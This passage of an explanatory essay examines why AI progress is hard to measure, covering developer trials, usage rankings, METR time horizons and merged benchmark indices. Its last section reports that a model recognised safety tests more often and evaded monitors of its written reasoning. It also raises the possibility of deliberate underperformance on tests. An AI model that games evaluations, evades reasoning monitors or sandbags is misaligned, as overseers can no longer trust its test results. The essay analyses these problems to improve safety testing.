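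People can also be wrong about how much a model helps them. In 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

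That slowdown may well be out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no effect. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because many developers were no longer willing to do certain tasks without AI. But the developers' earlier impressions were still wrong about the tools they were using at the time.

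In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Goedecke argues that only long use on real work can show whether a new model is good. He points out that the mood at GPT-5's launch was very negative, yet three months later GPT-5 and its coding version had proved very strong at tasks they carry out by themselves. Goedecke often gives a model a problem he is also working on. He argues that someone who has not worked on the problem cannot tell whether the model's solution is any good.

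Working alongside a model on real tasks is a better test than a handful of trick questions, and a good way to check its answers. But it doesn't reliably show how much time the model saves. The developers in METR's study were doing real work too, and they still misjudged their speed. Measuring the time saved requires timing work done with and without the model. The judge also has to be skilled enough to recognize differences in ability. Goedecke says he would lose to chess programs from the early 1980s, so he could not tell by playing modern programs that they are far stronger.

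A model's successor can also come out within months. The Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its web-development leaderboard on 5 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so anyone who needed three months to judge the first would have finished after the second was added.

### Paying customers

Karpathy suggested another source, OpenRouter's ranking, on the day Willison wrote about the Arena dispute. OpenRouter lets software developers use models from many companies and switch between them easily. It ranks models by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that its customers process with each. Karpathy argued that these customers have real work to do, run their own private tests and have an incentive to choose well. He thought such a ranking could become "very difficult to game", though OpenRouter's usage was not yet large or varied enough.

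Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison used every day, was 20th on the Arena but first on OpenRouter, with 1.21 trillion tokens that month. Willison thought the OpenRouter ranking matched his sense of which models were most useful for building software. His view is some support for the proposal, but he is one of the developers whose tastes the ranking is likely to reflect.

Price heavily affects the ranking, and Karpathy acknowledged that customers were voting on a mixture of ability and cost. DeepSeek's V3 0324 model appeared twice, and customers used 441 billion tokens on the free version and 200 billion on the paid one. Ability can't explain the difference, because both are the same model. A company could therefore climb the ranking by giving its model away, and an excellent but expensive model would rank low, as GPT-4.5 probably would have.

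Willison worried mainly that one large customer could change the ranking by switching models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was second that month with 1.04 trillion tokens, and GPT-4o-mini was third with 503 billion. If a single customer had moved 300 billion tokens from Gemini to GPT-4o-mini, the two would have changed places, although neither had become better or worse. Counting customers instead of tokens would reduce this problem, but it would give a hobbyist the same weight as a company that had tested the models thoroughly.

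OpenRouter's figures also leave out most users, including companies that buy directly from Anthropic and people with ChatGPT subscriptions. Zuckerberg said in the same podcast interview that Meta would judge its models mainly by what people do and report in its own products. That would cover more ordinary users, but outsiders can't check Meta's figures, and people using a Meta product are choosing only among the models Meta offers.

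## Can anyone still tell how fast AI is improving?

Inflated benchmark scores can still show real progress, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight, provided the error stays about the same. Contamination and benchmaxxing could create a false trend only by getting worse with each generation of models. Karpathy's account of RLVR gives some reason to think they have, so the trend needs checking against evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks.

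### Results that need no benchmark

The clearest evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). No model could have memorised the proof, because none existed, and the result doesn't depend on voters' taste or a possibly faulty answer key. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026).

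These proofs suggest that high scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, reflect real mathematical ability. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Training on similar problems may explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it, because models are also solving research problems that nobody had solved before. Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models, however, because their scores are too close to the maximum.

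Epoch now also has a benchmark made of unsolved research problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, so there are no existing answers to leak. Epoch's staff discuss the benchmark in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast episode.

But proofs are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Companies choose which problems to attack and have little reason to publicise failures, and there is no obvious way to measure how much harder one famous conjecture is than another. Proofs are also weak evidence of abilities outside mathematics.

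### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, which ran the trial of software developers, has the best-known measure of speed. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length at which it succeeds half the time on tasks like METR's. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do half of everything that takes a person that long.

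Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

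On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

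The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the smooth trend suggests. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Cotra blames this uncertainty mainly on saturation. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few were hard enough to test the newest models.

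For example, suppose b = 1 and a model attempts ten tasks of eight hours each. A model with a 12-hour horizon should solve about six of them, and a model with a 66-hour horizon about nine. A more than fivefold difference in horizon therefore changes the score by only about three tasks, and luck alone could easily account for one or two of those.

METR responded by adding much longer tasks, but it is now uncertain how long humans take to complete them. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring them would mean paying experts to spend weeks on each task, and a reliable average would require several attempts. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes this as a general problem. In 2024, academics were shocked that the science test GPQA had cost around $100,000 to make, and tests that can challenge the best models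 have kept getting more expensive since.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. METR had averaged the times of successful human attempts, leaving out people who tried and failed, and treated the result as exact. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a large systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

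An error that differs between short and long tasks would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

A doubling may also not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easy to achieve, but the recent growth, at lengths of many hours, was not, so this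 correction doesn't support the view that progress has stalled.

### Work that is hard to mark

METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, and such tasks also suit RLVR. The November update therefore includes some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. In another, they graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models graded worse than people did and that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The verdict on the evaluations may be slightly harsh, since METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below" it.

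That is an improvement, but nobody can say how large, because there are few such tasks and the ratings have no unit from which to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the problem goes well beyond a few philosophical puzzles. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about the work their employees give to models. According to Faisal's summary, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

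The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred these models' horizons from Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores rather than using horizons measured by METR. Employees may also give a model tasks that are impossible or badly explained, an objection he discusses in an addendum. But it would take a great many impossible tasks to explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. METR's horizons therefore seem to greatly overstate how long a job a model can be expected to finish in an ordinary office.

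METR's time horizons could overstate what models can do in real work without overstating how fast they are improving. If real work were always 30 times harder than METR's tasks, the horizons for both would double at the same rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to progress on ordinary work. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and it still shows the models improving.

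### Can many tests be merged into one?

A single benchmark can compare only models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it, and models pass through that range quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, deal with this by stitching many benchmarks together. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

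score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0 and a hard one has D = 4, both with a = 1. A model with C = 1 scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. A model with C = 5 scores 99% and 73%. Neither benchmark compares the two models well, because the stronger model is near the ceiling of the easy one and the weaker model is near the floor of the hard one. But models of middling ability get informative scores on both, which show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty and therefore how far apart the two models are in ability. The Intelligence Index, from the company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of scores on several tests. This is easier to understand, but the index saturates as its tests do.

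Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses several such measures and finds a clear acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. METR found a further acceleration at Anthropic, estimating that capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. It also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

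To show acceleration, an index must also measure how much better one model is than another, not just which is better. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can only put models in order. Suppose four yearly models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the order but turns steady progress into acceleration. Epoch's index avoids this only by assuming that scores rise with ability along the curve above. That assumption is reasonable, but the acceleration is only as certain as the assumption. Human time is a more natural unit, which is much of the appeal of METR's chart, although Fithian's results show that this scale is uneven in places too.

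Merging tests cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose each test's score for a model is off by about 10 points for reasons specific to that test, and all the scores are off by another 5 points in the same direction. The typical error of one test is then √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Averaging 20 tests reduces it to √(10²/20 + 5²), or about 5.5, and averaging a thousand would still leave an error of about 5. Epoch acknowledges that its own measures share a bias because they draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where RLVR works best, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

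The main weakness of Karpathy's ensemble of private evaluations is that private tests, like public ones, tend to favour tasks that are easy to mark. An ensemble would help most if it included different kinds of task, such as judgement tasks and messy office work, even if each of these gave a less precise measurement than another hundred coding problems.

Kearns uses statistics to look for what a collection of benchmarks has in common. Psychologists do this with people by looking for a few underlying abilities that explain scores on many tests. When the same method is applied to language models, the abilities it finds mostly reflect size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists' methods based on scaling laws, the formulas that predict performance from size, also mostly capture size, and they ignore errors in the scores. In Kearns's statistical model, size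 influences the abilities, and the abilities plus random error determine the scores. It fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than the psychologists' method did, and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the scaling-law method.

This is good evidence that the method gets closer to construct validity than averaging benchmark scores does. The method is harder to apply to the models people argue about most, because the leading companies seldom disclose their models' size. It also can't reveal an ability that none of the benchmarks test.

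The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is more hopeful about benchmarks than most of their critics. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt grants the familiar complaints about gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world. But the method worked for decades. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, did whatever they liked with the training set, and ranked their models on the test set. In 2012, the results of one such contest, ImageNet, led the field to take up deep learning.

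Training on the open internet has blurred the line between training and test sets, and private or new questions can partly restore it. That would repair benchmarks for ranking models, their original purpose. Measuring the speed of progress also requires a sound scale, which a clean test set doesn't provide.

### Why do people disagree about progress?

In April 2026 Karpathy suggested on X why people hold such different views of AI. Many had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged the technology by that version's blunders. Others paid for the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them for programming, mathematics or research, where recent gains had been enormous. He thought both groups were accurately describing what they saw. A free voice assistant could fail a silly question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, while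 Codex spent an hour successfully reorganising a large program.

He gave two reasons for the difference. RLVR works well on code and mathematics, but a reward for good writing or advice is hard to define. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so AI companies put more of their staff on it.

The first reason fits what METR and Epoch found, but the account doesn't explain every disagreement. Naam and METR's researchers both look at the newest models doing technical work, and they still disagree about how capable those models are. Much of that dispute is over which tasks count. Heavy use also doesn't make someone a reliable judge, as METR's trial showed when developers misjudged their own speed.

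People can also disagree about a model because some judge it by its best work and others by its mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if they got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

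Small error rates can produce a drop of that size without any hidden weakness. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time. The questions were also chosen from ones that some model had got wrong, so they overstate how often models fail at easy things in general. But someone who relies on a model all day will meet those failures, and a single-try score of 97% doesn't show how often. Models can fail this way and still produce the proofs in mathematics, because a hundred failed attempts do little harm there if a program can pick out the one that works.

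### What is a good safety result worth?

Companies also use tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The tests have to establish what the model cannot do, such as help someone make a weapon, and what it will not do, such as deceive its users. A low score on a hard test of a dangerous ability is reassuring, but once a model saturates every available test of that ability, its scores can't show whether it is slightly or far above the level they measure. Anthropic has already had to rely on opinion in one such case. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts that the company asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said no.

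Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise them. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

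A good test result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test, even though recognising it need not change what the model does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would misbehave in real use. A safe model always passes the safety test, while an unsafe one passes if it recognises the test and fails otherwise. If an unsafe model would recognise the test 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 2%. If it would recognise the test 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%.

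A failure still counts in full, because a model that misbehaves even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to behave better when unobserved. Low scores on dangerous abilities become less trustworthy, because a model could in principle underperform on purpose. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The comparison works only if the model's written reasoning shows whether it has recognised the test, which is harder to assume of a model that is better at evading monitors of that reasoning. Records of how a model behaves in real use avoid much of the problem, but the company gets most of them only after releasing the model.
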